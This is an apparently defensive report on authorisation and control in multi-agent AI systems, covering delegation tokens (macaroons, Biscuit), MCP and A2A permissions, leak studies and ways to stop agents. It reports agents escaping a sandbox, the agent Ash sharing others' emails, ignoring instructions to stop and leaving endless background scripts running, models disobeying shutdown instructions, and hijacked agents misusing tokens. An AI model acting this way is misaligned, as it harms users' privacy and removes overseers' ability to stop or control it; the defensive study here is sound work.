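- *s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, "order = 1042")
- *s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, "amount ≤ $500")
- *s*<sub>3</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>2</sub>, "time before 17:00")

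The coordinator receives the identifier, the three restrictions and *s*<sub>3</sub>, which serves as the token's signature. It doesn't receive the earlier codes. The supplier's agent then reports that only a lampshade worth $80 broke, so the coordinator adds a restriction:

- *s*<sub>4</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>3</sub>, "amount ≤ $80")

It gives the payments agent the identifier, all four restrictions and *s*<sub>4</sub>, and keeps *s*<sub>3</sub> to itself.

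When the payments agent requests a refund, the payment service starts from *k*, recomputes the chain over the restrictions in the token, and compares the result with the signature. It then tests the request against every restriction. A $200 request at 16:00 is for the right order, arrives in time and is below $500, but it exceeds $80, so the service refuses it.

A hijacked payments agent cannot get around the limit by editing the token. If it deletes the last restriction, it needs *s*<sub>3</sub> as the signature, and it cannot compute *s*<sub>3</sub> from *s*<sub>4</sub>. If it changes $80 to $500, the recomputed signature no longer matches. It can add "amount ≤ $500" at the end, but the $80 limit still applies because every restriction must hold.

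The $500 limit holds even if an attacker controls the whole team, because the payment service set it before any agent received the token. The $80 limit depends on the coordinator. A hijacked coordinator could pass on its own token unchanged, and the payments agent could then refund up to $500. The coordinator must also keep *s*<sub>3</sub> out of the shared channel, because a macaroon is still a bearer token. To reduce the risk from a leak, whoever issues the token can restrict where it works, for example to a single network address.

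These restrictions apply to one request at a time. Seven refunds of $80 would each satisfy the limits but total $560. The payment service therefore has to keep a running total for order 1042 or accept the token only once.

Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation to be a restriction that requires proof from a third party. The payment service could use one to require that the warehouse confirm the return. Before giving the token to the coordinator, the payment service creates a fresh key and adds two encrypted copies of it to the token. The warehouse's software can decrypt one copy, which comes with the condition it has to check, and the payment service can decrypt the other. If the scanner shows that the item came back, the warehouse's software uses the key to issue a second macaroon as proof, which might expire after a few minutes. The payments agent sends both macaroons with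 its request, and the payment service decrypts its copy of the key to check the proof. The agents never learn the key, so they can't forge the warehouse's confirmation.

Macaroons have a drawback when several companies are involved. Verifying one requires *k*, and anyone who has *k* can create a macaroon with any permissions the service offers. The payment service therefore can't let the supplier check its tokens without also letting the supplier forge them. Madden (2024), in *Macaroons*, adds the practical objection that the format has no official standard.

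Biscuit tokens avoid the shared secret by using public-key signatures. According to the documentation of Biscuit's Rust library, a token is a chain of signed blocks. The first block lists the rights the issuer grants, and its signature also covers the public key for the next block. The token's holder has the matching private key and can therefore sign another block of restrictions without contacting the issuer. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can verify the chain but cannot use that key to issue tokens. In the documentation's example, a token with four file permissions takes 249 bytes, and a version narrowed to reading one file takes 385 bytes.

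Biscuit also has a fixed language for restrictions. A macaroon's restriction is only a string of bytes, and Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that each developer had to design a way to write and test conditions. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a logic language, in which a rule can require, for example, that the resource is a certain file and the operation is "read". A rule in a later block cannot add to the rights in the first block. Revoking a token before it expires requires a record outside the token, and the documentation lists revocation as a problem Biscuit is not designed to solve.

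| | Token Exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the token | The authorisation server, on request | Any holder, without contacting anyone | Any holder, without contacting anyone |
| Can a holder widen it? | Only if the server's policy allows it | No | No |
| Who can verify it | Depends on the kind of token | Only a service with the secret key | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
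| Record of earlier agents | The nested "act" field | Not required | Not required |

The retailer's payment service both issues and checks its own tokens, so macaroons would be enough. If the supplier's systems also had to check them, Biscuit would be safer.

### A test with a central broker

Dantuluri and Sundi list eight requirements for delegation between agents. Authority must trace back to a human grant, narrow at every step, and work only for the agent that received it. Credentials must be short-lived, keys must change automatically, and revocation must reach the enforcement points promptly. Logs must resist tampering and connect each action to a delegation chain. Software outside the model must make every access decision.

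Dantuluri and Sundi compared the defaults of four widely used systems with this list of eight requirements. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default, though none of them is presented as an authorisation system. MCP fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met several others. The paper's two tables are inconsistent about which ones, as one lists partial support for key changes and revocation and the other lists partial support for audit. Both tables show that MCP does not narrow permissions from one agent to the next.

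They then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new, short-lived token with narrower permissions, bound to the receiving agent's workload identity. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token and its restrictions without using a model.

The test used 2,000 generated delegation scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 when agents passed on an unrestricted bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and each exchange about 5.4 microseconds.

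These results show that the broker applied its own rules correctly, but they are weak evidence about how much safer a working team would be. The figure of 1.5 is the average size of the tasks delegated in the scenarios, so broader tasks would have given a larger number. Random tokens would almost never carry a valid signature, so the forgery test mostly rules out crude errors, such as accepting a malformed token. The tests used no language model, the broker has not been connected to any of the four systems, and the code is not public. The measurements come from this test program, not from LLM Shield, the related product that the authors' company sells.

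The reason for the reduction is more persuasive than its size. A hijacked sub-agent with an unrestricted token gains power every time the company adds a tool, whereas with a narrowed token its power depends on the task, not on the number of tools. It is also hard to argue that such checks are too slow, because the decision times are short compared with a model's reply, which takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. A broker on another machine would add network delay, however.

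### Delegation in MCP and A2A

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent's software acts as a client, and a server offers it tools. The current specification, *Authorization* (2026), makes authorisation optional and defines it only for connections over HTTP, the web's transfer protocol. Tools that run as local programs are meant to take their credentials from the environment they run in.

For servers that use authorisation, the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and the server must check that the token was issued for it. A server may not forward a client's token to another service. This stops the operator of one tool from using a customer's token at another, and it means a server that calls a second service needs a separate token. But MCP does not require the separate token to grant narrower permissions than the first.

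Many servers don't even meet the existing rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which over 40 per cent offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers with OAuth, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw.

A2A, the protocol for passing tasks between agents, includes a procedure for when an agent finds that it lacks a permission. AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity and discovery software for agents, describes the procedure in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*.

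Suppose the lampshade for order 1042 turns out to have cost $120. The payments agent has a token for $80, so it pauses its task and marks it "authorisation required". The coordinator's own token covers $500, so it can issue a token for $120. If the settlement required $650, the coordinator would have to mark its own task the same way, and the request would go to the manager. A hijacked payments agent could invent the higher price and persuade the coordinator to raise its limit, but neither agent could exceed $500 without the manager's approval.

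A2A leaves the answer to this request almost entirely undefined, including what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how someone can withdraw it. Each company has to settle these points itself or with its partners. A working draft forbids agents to treat the pause as permission, or to assume that a credential for one step covers later messages in the same task.

An A2A request also does not name the operation it asks for. The receiving agent infers the operation from ordinary prose, so when the message arrives there is no precise operation to check against a rule such as "the coordinator may request refunds but not account changes". MCP calls do name a tool, and AGNTCY's existing software uses those names to let administrators allow a tool, deny it or require approval. The software checks the rule on each call, so a change can take effect on the next one.

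AGNTCY proposes a task authorisation that would fill the gap. This signed object would contain the name of the person who approved the action, the chain of agents, the A2A task number, the permitted action, the service and resource concerned, the holder's key and an expiry time. The payment service could check it without reading the conversation. AGNTCY's example, for restarting a server, has no field for an amount, which refunds would need.

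AGNTCY does not issue such objects today. Developers still have to agree on a format for them and on how services validate them. They also have to connect AGNTCY's approval prompts to the paused state in A2A, and give agents a way to declare the operation they are requesting. Under the proposal, a declaration could only reduce the sender's existing permissions, because otherwise a hijacked coordinator could gain a permission by claiming to have it.

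With this design, the manager would see the request for $650 alongside the original instruction to settle the complaint, which is useful context. But in A2A, an agent writes its own message explaining why it paused, so the approval screen would still have to take the order and the price from the retailer's database, as it would for a signed refund approval.

### Adding agents can copy authority or divide it

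Delegation often starts when an agent creates helpers. Chen and colleagues distinguish between replicating authority and separating it. If the retailer starts a second payments agent with the same permission, authority is replicated because either agent can issue a refund alone. Authority is separated if the payment service requires both a payments agent and the manager for a refund.

The AuthorityLens framework expresses the difference as a score. For each outcome in a fixed list, a participant gets 1 if it can bring the outcome about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two others, and 0 if it cannot contribute. The participant's score is the average over the list. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main agent could bring about 318 of 599 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user, so its score is (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

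Chen and colleagues examined 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI has four basic modes and an optional second model that reviews actions.

| Configuration | Outcomes reachable, out of 599 | Main agent's score | Score with Gemini's reviewer switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, two modes with approval | 597 | 0.764 | – |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | – |
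| OpenCode, Build and Plan | 537 | 0.896 | – |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 0.527 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 0.603 | 0.364 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 0.916 | 0.468 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 0.121 | 0.071 |

In Codex, each helper had the same score as the main agent, so starting a helper replicated the main agent's full authority. In OpenCode, even the Explore helper, intended for looking through code, scored 0.896 like the main agent, so a helper's name is a poor guide to what it can do. Gemini CLI's Investigator helper had narrower authority. It could bring about only outcomes that involve reading files, and it scored 0.115 in every mode without the reviewer.

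Gemini's reviewer separated authority. The number of reachable outcomes stayed the same, but almost all of them now required the reviewer. In Yolo mode, which asks the user to confirm only seven outcomes, this roughly halved the main agent's score. Plan mode reduced authority differently, by removing access to the command line, which made most outcomes unreachable.

The scores measure what participants can do, not how often they do it or how much harm would follow. Deleting a customer database and reading a settings file would count equally if both were on the list. A reviewer counts as a full participant even if it approves everything, or if it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews and one document could hijack both. Chen and colleagues may also have missed some routes to an outcome, in which case the systems have more authority than the table shows.

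The same distinction applies to the refund team's tokens. If the coordinator starts three helpers and gives each a copy of the macaroon for order 1042, three more participants can issue a refund. But if the macaroon requires the warehouse's confirmation, no helper can issue a refund without it, however many helpers there are. The retailer can therefore use extra agents to speed up the work and still have the payment service require independent evidence before it pays.

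### Harm within the limits

Even a perfectly narrowed token allows harm within its limits. If the customer invented the damage to order 1042, the payments agent can refund $80 to the right card before 17:00 and satisfy every restriction. Requiring the warehouse's confirmation gives better protection because it adds evidence that the customer does not control.

Tokens also have no effect on services that do not check them. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, narrower tokens from OpenAI could not have limited what the exposed Hugging Face credentials allowed. AGNTCY presents the incident as an example of agents with authority too broad for their task, but it also reports that the agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw.

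Vague tasks are harder to express as permissions in a token. "Settle the complaint about order 1042" might require a refund, a replacement, a discount or only an apology. AGNTCY acknowledges that a service cannot check a call against an objective written in prose. If the manager grants permissions for every possible remedy, a hijacked agent can use all of them. If the manager grants very few, the agents keep stopping to ask for approval, and Chen and colleagues point to evidence from Anthropic that people approve most permission requests they see. A sensible compromise is to let the agents choose the remedy and the wording but fix the order, the total cost and the recipient, since software can check all three.

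Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose one token lets the coordinator read customers' addresses so that it can arrange collections, and another lets it send the supplier's agent questions about damage. A hijacked coordinator could use the first to collect home addresses and the second to send them to the supplier. The address database would accept the first token and the message gateway would accept the second, because each is valid for its own step. The retailer would need a rule that covers both steps, like SEAgent's block on sending sensitive data by email. Dantuluri and Sundi regard such controls on information flow as a complement to narrow tokens, because a token limits what an agent may do but not where the information it has read may go.

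## Whose permissions apply in a channel that many share?

A narrowed token limits what the payments agent can ask of a service, but not who reads the answer. In a chain of delegation, the result normally goes back to whoever asked, but in a group channel everyone present reads it. One person asks, another may have to approve, and an agent acts with somebody's credentials. These participants have different permissions, so the operator must decide whose apply.

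Suppose the retailer adds a clerk to the refund team's channel and lets the coordinator look up records for anyone who asks. The coordinator can now read orders, shipping and salaries, because it also helps the manager plan shifts. The others may see the following:

- Manager: {orders, shipping, salaries}
- Clerk: {orders, shipping}
- Supplier's agent: {shipping}

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is to use the agent's own permissions. If the clerk asks what a colleague earns, the coordinator looks it up and posts the figure in the channel, where the supplier's agent also reads it. Ash, the agent that sent other people's emails to a non-owner, in effect followed this rule.

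The coordinator could instead use the requester's permissions. It would then refuse the clerk's question about salaries. But if the manager asked the same question, the coordinator would post the answer where the clerk and the supplier's agent could read it.

A stricter rule allows only what all readers may see, which is the intersection of their sets:

{orders, shipping, salaries} ∩ {orders, shipping} ∩ {shipping} = {shipping}

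Nothing leaks, but the manager and the clerk can no longer look up an order in their own channel. If someone with no permissions joins, the coordinator can't post any records. If newcomers can read old messages, the rule must also cover future readers.

Finally, the coordinator could write a separate answer for each reader. The manager would see all three kinds of record, the clerk would see orders and shipping, and the supplier's agent would see only shipping.

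| Rule | Manager asks about salaries | Clerk asks about orders | Clerk asks about salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own permissions | Leaks to the clerk and the supplier's agent | Leaks to the supplier's agent | Leaks to the clerk and the supplier's agent |
| Requester's permissions | Leaks to the clerk and the supplier's agent | Leaks to the supplier's agent | Refused |
| What all readers share | Withheld, even from the manager | Withheld, even from the clerk | Refused |
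| Separate answers | Only the manager sees the answer | The manager and the clerk see it | The clerk gets a refusal |

Separate answers look best in the table, but they mean the participants no longer share one conversation. If the manager replies "that's too much for a junior packer", the clerk learns something about a salary from a message the coordinator never checked.

Language models are also poor at keeping different users' permissions separate. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that developers train models mostly on conversations with one user. When several people take part, the software usually merges their messages into a single user's turn, with names written into the text. They tested 26 models. In one test, the model controlled access to confidential records, such as a salary database, and some simulated users falsely claimed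 to have authorisation. Privacy violations became more frequent as conversations went on.

*Harness-MU* (2026) describes a system in which a planning model first decides how to respond to each user, and another model then writes the answers. The planner receives a list of who is authorised, with instructions not to change it and not to write notes such as "only the manager can access this", because they reveal who has access. But a model may not follow its instructions. It would be safer to run the model once per reader and give each run only the records that reader may see, although the retailer would pay for three runs instead of one.

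### What both are allowed to do

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent doing a task for one person keep its own identity and that each request also carry that person's identity. The agent may then do only what both are allowed to do, and the logs show both names.

This rule limits each request to the intersection of the agent's permissions and the requester's. It stops the clerk from using the coordinator to look up salaries. It also lets the retailer block salary lookups for everyone in the channel by removing salary access from the coordinator's own permissions.

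Thakker's rule works when the requester is the only reader, but it can fail in a shared channel. If the manager asks about salaries, and both the manager and the coordinator may see them, the coordinator fetches the figures and posts them in the channel, where the clerk and the supplier's agent also read them. The coordinator should post only what it, the requester and all the readers may see, which here is again {shipping}. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends that an agent's permissions be consistent with those of the users who will receive its output.

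The readers' permissions should limit only what the coordinator posts. The supplier's agent has no right to issue refunds, but its presence in the channel should not stop the manager from ordering one. The retailer should therefore check the agent's and the requester's permissions before an action, and the readers' permissions before the coordinator posts the result.

### Mattermost's model

Mattermost is a workplace chat system, and its *Multiplayer Tool Calling* defines four roles for each tool call in a channel. The initiator is the person who called on the agent. The approver, who may accept or reject the call, is always the initiator. The executor is the identity under which the tool runs, which is also the initiator's. If the tool belongs to an outside service with individual logins, Mattermost uses the initiator's own token. Everyone else who can read the channel is an observer.

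Suppose the manager asks Mattermost's agent about salaries. Observers see the name of the tool but not the details of the request. Earlier versions showed these details to the whole channel before the initiator had approved anything. When the manager clicks "Accept", the server confirms that the click came from the manager's account before running the tool. The manager then chooses "Share", which shows the request and the result to the channel, or "Keep Private", which hides both from observers. Mattermost has no button to reverse "Share".

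Only the person who triggered the agent can approve its tool call, and not even an administrator can do it for them. Otherwise, as Mattermost explains, a tool could run with one person's credentials at another person's request, which is the confused deputy problem. If the person ignores the call, it never runs. If an automated account triggers the agent, nobody can approve its calls, so the agent can use at most the tools that administrators have cleared to run without approval everywhere. For example, an outside company's bot could not start a salary search that needs approval.

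Administrators choose one of three settings for each tool:

- Ask before every call.
- Run automatically in private conversations, but ask in channels.
- Run automatically everywhere.

The third setting also skips the choice between "Share" and "Keep Private", so the result goes straight to the channel. Mattermost recommends it only for tools that read data and enforce permissions themselves. Even such a tool may enforce the wrong person's permissions. If the manager starts a search, it can return posts from a private channel that the manager may read and display them to the clerk. By default, Mattermost's own search tools run automatically only in private conversations, and administrators have to decide whether to let them do so elsewhere.

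Administrators are also responsible for restricting what each person's token can do at outside services. Some tools use one shared key instead of individual logins. The key determines what those tools can read, so the agent's own permissions apply again, no matter who asks. The whole feature was experimental when version 2 launched, and administrators had to switch it on.

Mattermost therefore applies the requester's permissions to the action and asks the requester to judge what the readers may see. This is more flexible than a fixed intersection, but it depends on the manager remembering who is in the channel. "Share" also applies to the whole channel, so the manager can't show an order to the clerk and hide it from the supplier's agent. A private result stays available to the agent when it writes its next public reply. Mattermost says the reply will not reveal the result, but its documentation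 describes no check on the reply outside the model. If the model is the only safeguard, a hijacked agent could publish the result.

### Labels that travel with the data

A database's permissions no longer protect a record once an agent has copied it into a message. Information-flow labels attach restrictions to the data itself. One label specifies who may read an item, and another specifies how far the system can trust it. When an agent combines several items, the result takes the strictest read restriction and the lowest trust level among its sources.

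Suppose the coordinator writes a report on broken lampshades from three sources.

| Source | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates | Manager, clerk, supplier's agent | High |
| Order values | Manager, clerk | High |
| A customer's email | Manager, clerk | Low |
| **The report** | **Manager, clerk** | **Low** |

Only the manager and the clerk may read all three sources, so only they may read the report. The report has a low trust level because one source is a customer's unverified claim. Software outside the model can then stop the report from being posted where the supplier's agent would see it, and the payment service can reject it as grounds for a refund. In Help Net Security's interview, Thakker similarly proposes that once an agent has read untrusted content, it should need someone's approval to send data out or do anything consequential.

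Labels are easy to lose when an agent rewrites information. If the coordinator summarises the report as "lampshade returns cost us $3,000 this month" and software stores only that sentence, the next agent cannot tell that the figure was meant for the manager and the clerk. In their survey of multi-agent security, Yang and colleagues warn that individually valid exchanges can become unsafe in combination if summaries or updates to stored state lose the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs. Long-term memory makes the loss worse, because another agent may read the sentence weeks later and compressing notes for storage often removes labels, as it did in Hu's tests.

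The label should therefore be stored outside the text that a model rewrites, for example in a separate field of the memory store that agents cannot edit. When a model summarises ten entries, ordinary software can work out the summary's label from the labels of all ten, whatever the model writes.

This method is safe but soon becomes very restrictive. Software can't determine which parts of its input a model used, so it must assume that the model used everything. If the coordinator reads the salary table at nine o'clock to plan shifts, only the manager can read any of its later messages in that session, so at ten it can't tell the supplier's agent that a parcel has arrived. Likewise, reading one customer email makes all the coordinator's later output untrusted. In a busy channel, the agents could soon be unable to post anything useful.

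The retailer can avoid much of this by starting a fresh session for each task, so that nothing from shift planning carries over into the session that handles parcels. It can also give the manager and the clerk a channel without the supplier's agent. In the remaining cases, an authorized person can relax a label, for example by releasing one order's value to the supplier. Each release weakens the protection, so it should specify the item and the new readers.

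### What agents tell each other

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much confidential information agents pass around when nothing restricts them. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical task came with 29 confidential fields but needed only three. An agent booking an appointment, for example, needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Each of five models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

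| Where an unneeded field appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The two agents leaked less in their final answers than the single agent did, but shared more internally. In 41.7 per cent of all runs with two agents, an internal channel contained a field the task did not need, but the final answer contained none. These runs made up about three-fifths of the two-agent runs with any leak, and an audit of final answers alone would have missed them.

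A "leak" here means that an agent shared more data than the task required, even if no outsider saw it. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat this as a breach of data minimisation, the legal principle that organisations should use no more personal data than they need. An attacker who later hijacks the worker can also steal more. But a retailer that trusts both agents with the data may reasonably consider many of these leaks harmless.

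The rates also vary with the model and the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked between agents in 28.1 per cent of runs and Mistral Large in 96.2 per cent. All five models tested date from 2024. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, 28 to 35 per cent of runs leaked between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the main test to its attacks, but differences in the tasks or the set-up are a more likely explanation. In their own breakdown, agents in the main test leaked in 69.3 per cent of runs without an attack and 66.3 per cent of runs under the strongest attacks.

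Filtering the final answer does not stop leaks in internal messages. In one set of tasks without attacks, a filter cut leaks in final answers from 48 to 1 per cent but left internal leaks at 31 per cent. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter that removed fields the task did not need from messages and memory. Over 120 tasks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. When they banned all sharing of sensitive data in another 50 tasks, success fell to between 35 and 65 per cent. The milder filter used a list of the fields each task needed, which experts had prepared in advance. An operator would have to write such a list for its own work.

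Simple text matching would catch few of these leaks. About 82 per cent were paraphrases, such as "is being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code, and the researchers needed another language model to detect them. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks agreed that 94 were leaks.

### Harmless answers that add up

A channel can reveal a secret even if it never shows anyone a record they aren't allowed to see. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, give the example of three agents with separate tables. One table links customer numbers to names, another lists purchases, and the third contains insurance claims. Someone who questions all three agents can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart, even though no single table contains that fact.

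Information-flow labels alone do not prevent this. Anyone who may read all three sources may also read the combination, however sensitive it is. The operator would need an extra rule that classifies names, purchases and claims as more secret together than separately, and would have to anticipate each dangerous combination.

Patil and colleagues tested whether agents could recognise such combinations in 119 scenarios, which included both sensitive and harmless conclusions. The attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, received a correct plan of which questions to ask, so the results approximate the worst case. Agents using Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, told only to reason step by step, prevented the sensitive conclusion in 31.1 and 34.1 per cent of cases respectively. They prevented the harmless conclusion equally often, so they were not distinguishing between the two. GPT-5 prevented 70.5 per cent of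 the sensitive conclusions.

The researchers then compared several defences. In one, each agent estimated what the questioner already knew and might be trying to learn. In another, the agents shared their histories of questions and answers and voted, and a single objection blocked a reply.

| Defending model | Defence | Sensitive conclusions prevented | Harmless conclusions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
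| Qwen3-32B | Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Estimating the questioner's aims | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Voting together | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Estimating the questioner's aims | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Voting together | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Step-by-step reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% |
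| GPT-5 | Estimating the questioner's aims | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Voting together | 88.0% | 66.3% |

Patil and colleagues conclude that voting together gives the best balance. Their evidence is clearest with Gemini. With Qwen, a single agent that voted several times on its own reply came close. It prevented 97.1 per cent of sensitive conclusions and allowed 57.4 per cent of harmless ones, an average of about 77 per cent, compared with 78 for voting together. With GPT-5, estimating the questioner's aims had a slightly better average than voting together. Voting together also requires a shared record of everything the agents have told the questioner, so anyone who can read it has all that information in one place. Models make all these decisions, so an attacker who hijacks them can switch the defence off.

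### Budgets for one-to-many sessions

An operator can also limit how many messages agents exchange. *MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) extends SAGA's contact rules and uses cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. An agent's owner decides which agents it may contact or answer, how many sessions it may have with them, how many messages it may send in a session, and how long it may stay active. In a one-to-many session, a coordinator works with several agents under one total budget.

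MAGIQ counts messages with a chain of hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. For a budget of three messages, the coordinator starts from a secret value *s*<sub>0</sub> and computes

*s*<sub>1</sub> = H(*s*<sub>0</sub>), *s*<sub>2</sub> = H(*s*<sub>1</sub>), *s*<sub>3</sub> = H(*s*<sub>2</sub>).

The owner's software signs *s*<sub>3</sub> and the number three. The coordinator includes *s*<sub>2</sub> in its first message, and the recipient checks that hashing it gives *s*<sub>3</sub>. The second message includes *s*<sub>1</sub>, and the third includes *s*<sub>0</sub>. The coordinator then has nothing left to reveal and needs the owner's signature to start another chain. The real computation also includes the session and the recipient, so the coordinator can't reuse a chain elsewhere.

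If the manager allows 30 messages to three agents, the coordinator makes three chains of ten. MAGIQ combines the ends of the chains into a single code, so the owner signs once instead of three times. Each recipient gets a short proof that its chain belongs to the signed set. In the basic version, the coordinator must choose the agents before the session starts.

Avizeh and colleagues prove that MAGIQ's protocols behave like an ideal system in which a trusted party enforces the contact lists and budgets, even when other protocols run alongside them. The proof also covers keeping messages secret from outsiders, detecting altered messages, and tracing each message to its sender and that agent's owner. It holds even if the attacker controls the network, has a quantum computer and coordinates all the hijacked agents.

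The guarantees depend on several assumptions. Owners and the authority that certifies their keys must be trustworthy, and the owners' software must run on protected hardware. The central Provider may try to learn who contacts whom, but it must follow the protocol. Time limits need a reliable shared clock. In each pair of communicating agents, at least one must be honest, because two hijacked agents can ignore their budgets. The proof also assumes that the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts, but an attacker who uses prompt injection can pick new targets during a session.

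In tests with a coordinator and two other agents, MAGIQ added only 0.336 seconds to tasks in which the models took between 10 and 67 seconds. It used about 89 kilobytes of data to set up a session between two agents, compared with about 2 kilobytes for SAGA.

MAGIQ does not decide who may read which data. Its one-to-many session is a set of separate conversations, so the supplier's agent does not automatically see what the coordinator tells the payments agent. But the coordinator can still carry information from one conversation to another. A budget of ten messages would not prevent it from passing on a salary, which fits in one. Budgets are also a weak defence against someone who pieces facts together, since the attacker in one of Patil and colleagues' scenarios needed only four kinds of record. The retailer would still have to check each message's content against what its recipient may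 see.

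## How does an operator stop a conversation between agents?

A message budget eventually ends a session, but a manager who sees false refunds going out needs to stop the agents sooner. No single switch will do that. Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so turning off one server leaves the others working. The refund team is far smaller but has the same problem, because its agents run on both the retailer's and the supplier's servers, its tasks wait in a queue, and the payment service pays whoever presents a valid credential.

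### Five ways to stop

The manager can cancel a task, end the agents' processes, revoke their credentials, close the channel to some or all of them, or tell them to stop, but each of these methods leaves something running.

| Act | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Telling agents to stop | Whatever the models agree to stop | Everything else, including scripts that the agents started earlier |
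| Cancelling a task | One task, if the receiver supports cancellation | Other tasks, and work that the receiver has passed on |
| Ending a process | The program and its requests to the model | Scheduled jobs, separate programs it started, requests that a service has already accepted |
| Revoking a credential | New calls to services that check for revocation | The agent itself, and its calls to services that do not check |
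| Closing the channel or removing a member | Messages through that channel | Each agent's own work, and contact through other channels |

Telling agents to stop is the quickest way to end a conversation between them, and the least reliable. Shapira and colleagues describe an incident in which a researcher demanded that the agent Ash leave a Discord server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again each time someone new addressed it. It had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, so even a perfectly obedient model would have failed. Tests have found that some models do not always obey a shutdown instruction. A reliable stop therefore has to work without the model's cooperation.

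Ending an agent's process works whatever the model does, but other software may start it again. Many platforms restart any program that exits because they treat every exit as a crash, so the manager has to set the platform to keep the payments agent off. If the payment service accepted a refund request just before the process ended, the money will still go out, but the agent will never record the result. The retailer can use the single-use number in the signed approval record to check afterwards whether the refund went through.

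Removing the supplier's agent from an encrypted group changes the keys, so the agent can no longer read or write messages there. But it keeps running on the supplier's servers, where the retailer cannot stop it.

### Cancellation in A2A and MCP

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a Cancel Task operation. The receiver must attempt the cancellation, but the protocol doesn't guarantee success. The task may already have finished, or the receiver may be unable to cancel it at its current stage, in which case it returns an error. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for developers, says callers should expect no more updates about a cancelled task "if supported", but an absence of updates doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

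Some servers accept cancellation requests but never cancel the task. Glama's *cancel task* reproduces the code of an A2A server that looks up the task and, if it exists, always answers that it cannot be cancelled. *Cancel task*, from the defence company Anduril's documentation for its own task system, also leaves the decision to the receiving agent once the task has reached it, and requires that agent to give a reason if it refuses.

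A2A is designed to let agents work together without revealing their plans or tools, which makes cancellation hard to verify across companies. If the retailer cancels a damage report, it cannot see whether the supplier's agent has stopped working on it. If the supplier's agent has passed part of the task to a courier's agent, the supplier's software must also send a separate cancellation to the courier's agent.

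MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, is similarly permissive. In the November 2025 version, either side can cancel a request by sending a notification with the request's ID. The receiver "should" then stop work and free its resources, but in internet standards "should" allows exceptions for good reasons. The receiver may ignore the notification if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. Notifications get no reply, so the sender cannot tell whether the receiver complied.

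The same version has an experimental feature for long-running tasks, and a request to cancel one does get a reply. The receiver must mark the task as cancelled, but it only "should" try to stop the work. The task then keeps the status "cancelled" even if the work finishes. A manager who relied on that status could believe that a refund had been stopped when the money had already been sent.

So neither protocol obliges the receiver to stop. Cancellation is still useful, because a well-behaved agent will stop when asked, which saves time and money. But if the receiver may be hijacked, the operator has to enforce the stop at a point it controls, such as the payment service.

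### The nine-day conversation

In one case, Shapira and colleagues tried to get agents stuck in endless loops. A researcher who did not own the agents first asked Ash to watch its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, found no changes and stopped. The researcher then asked it to record the time of its last check in a file while watching the same file for changes, so that every check would create a new change to detect. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what ten such files would do, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

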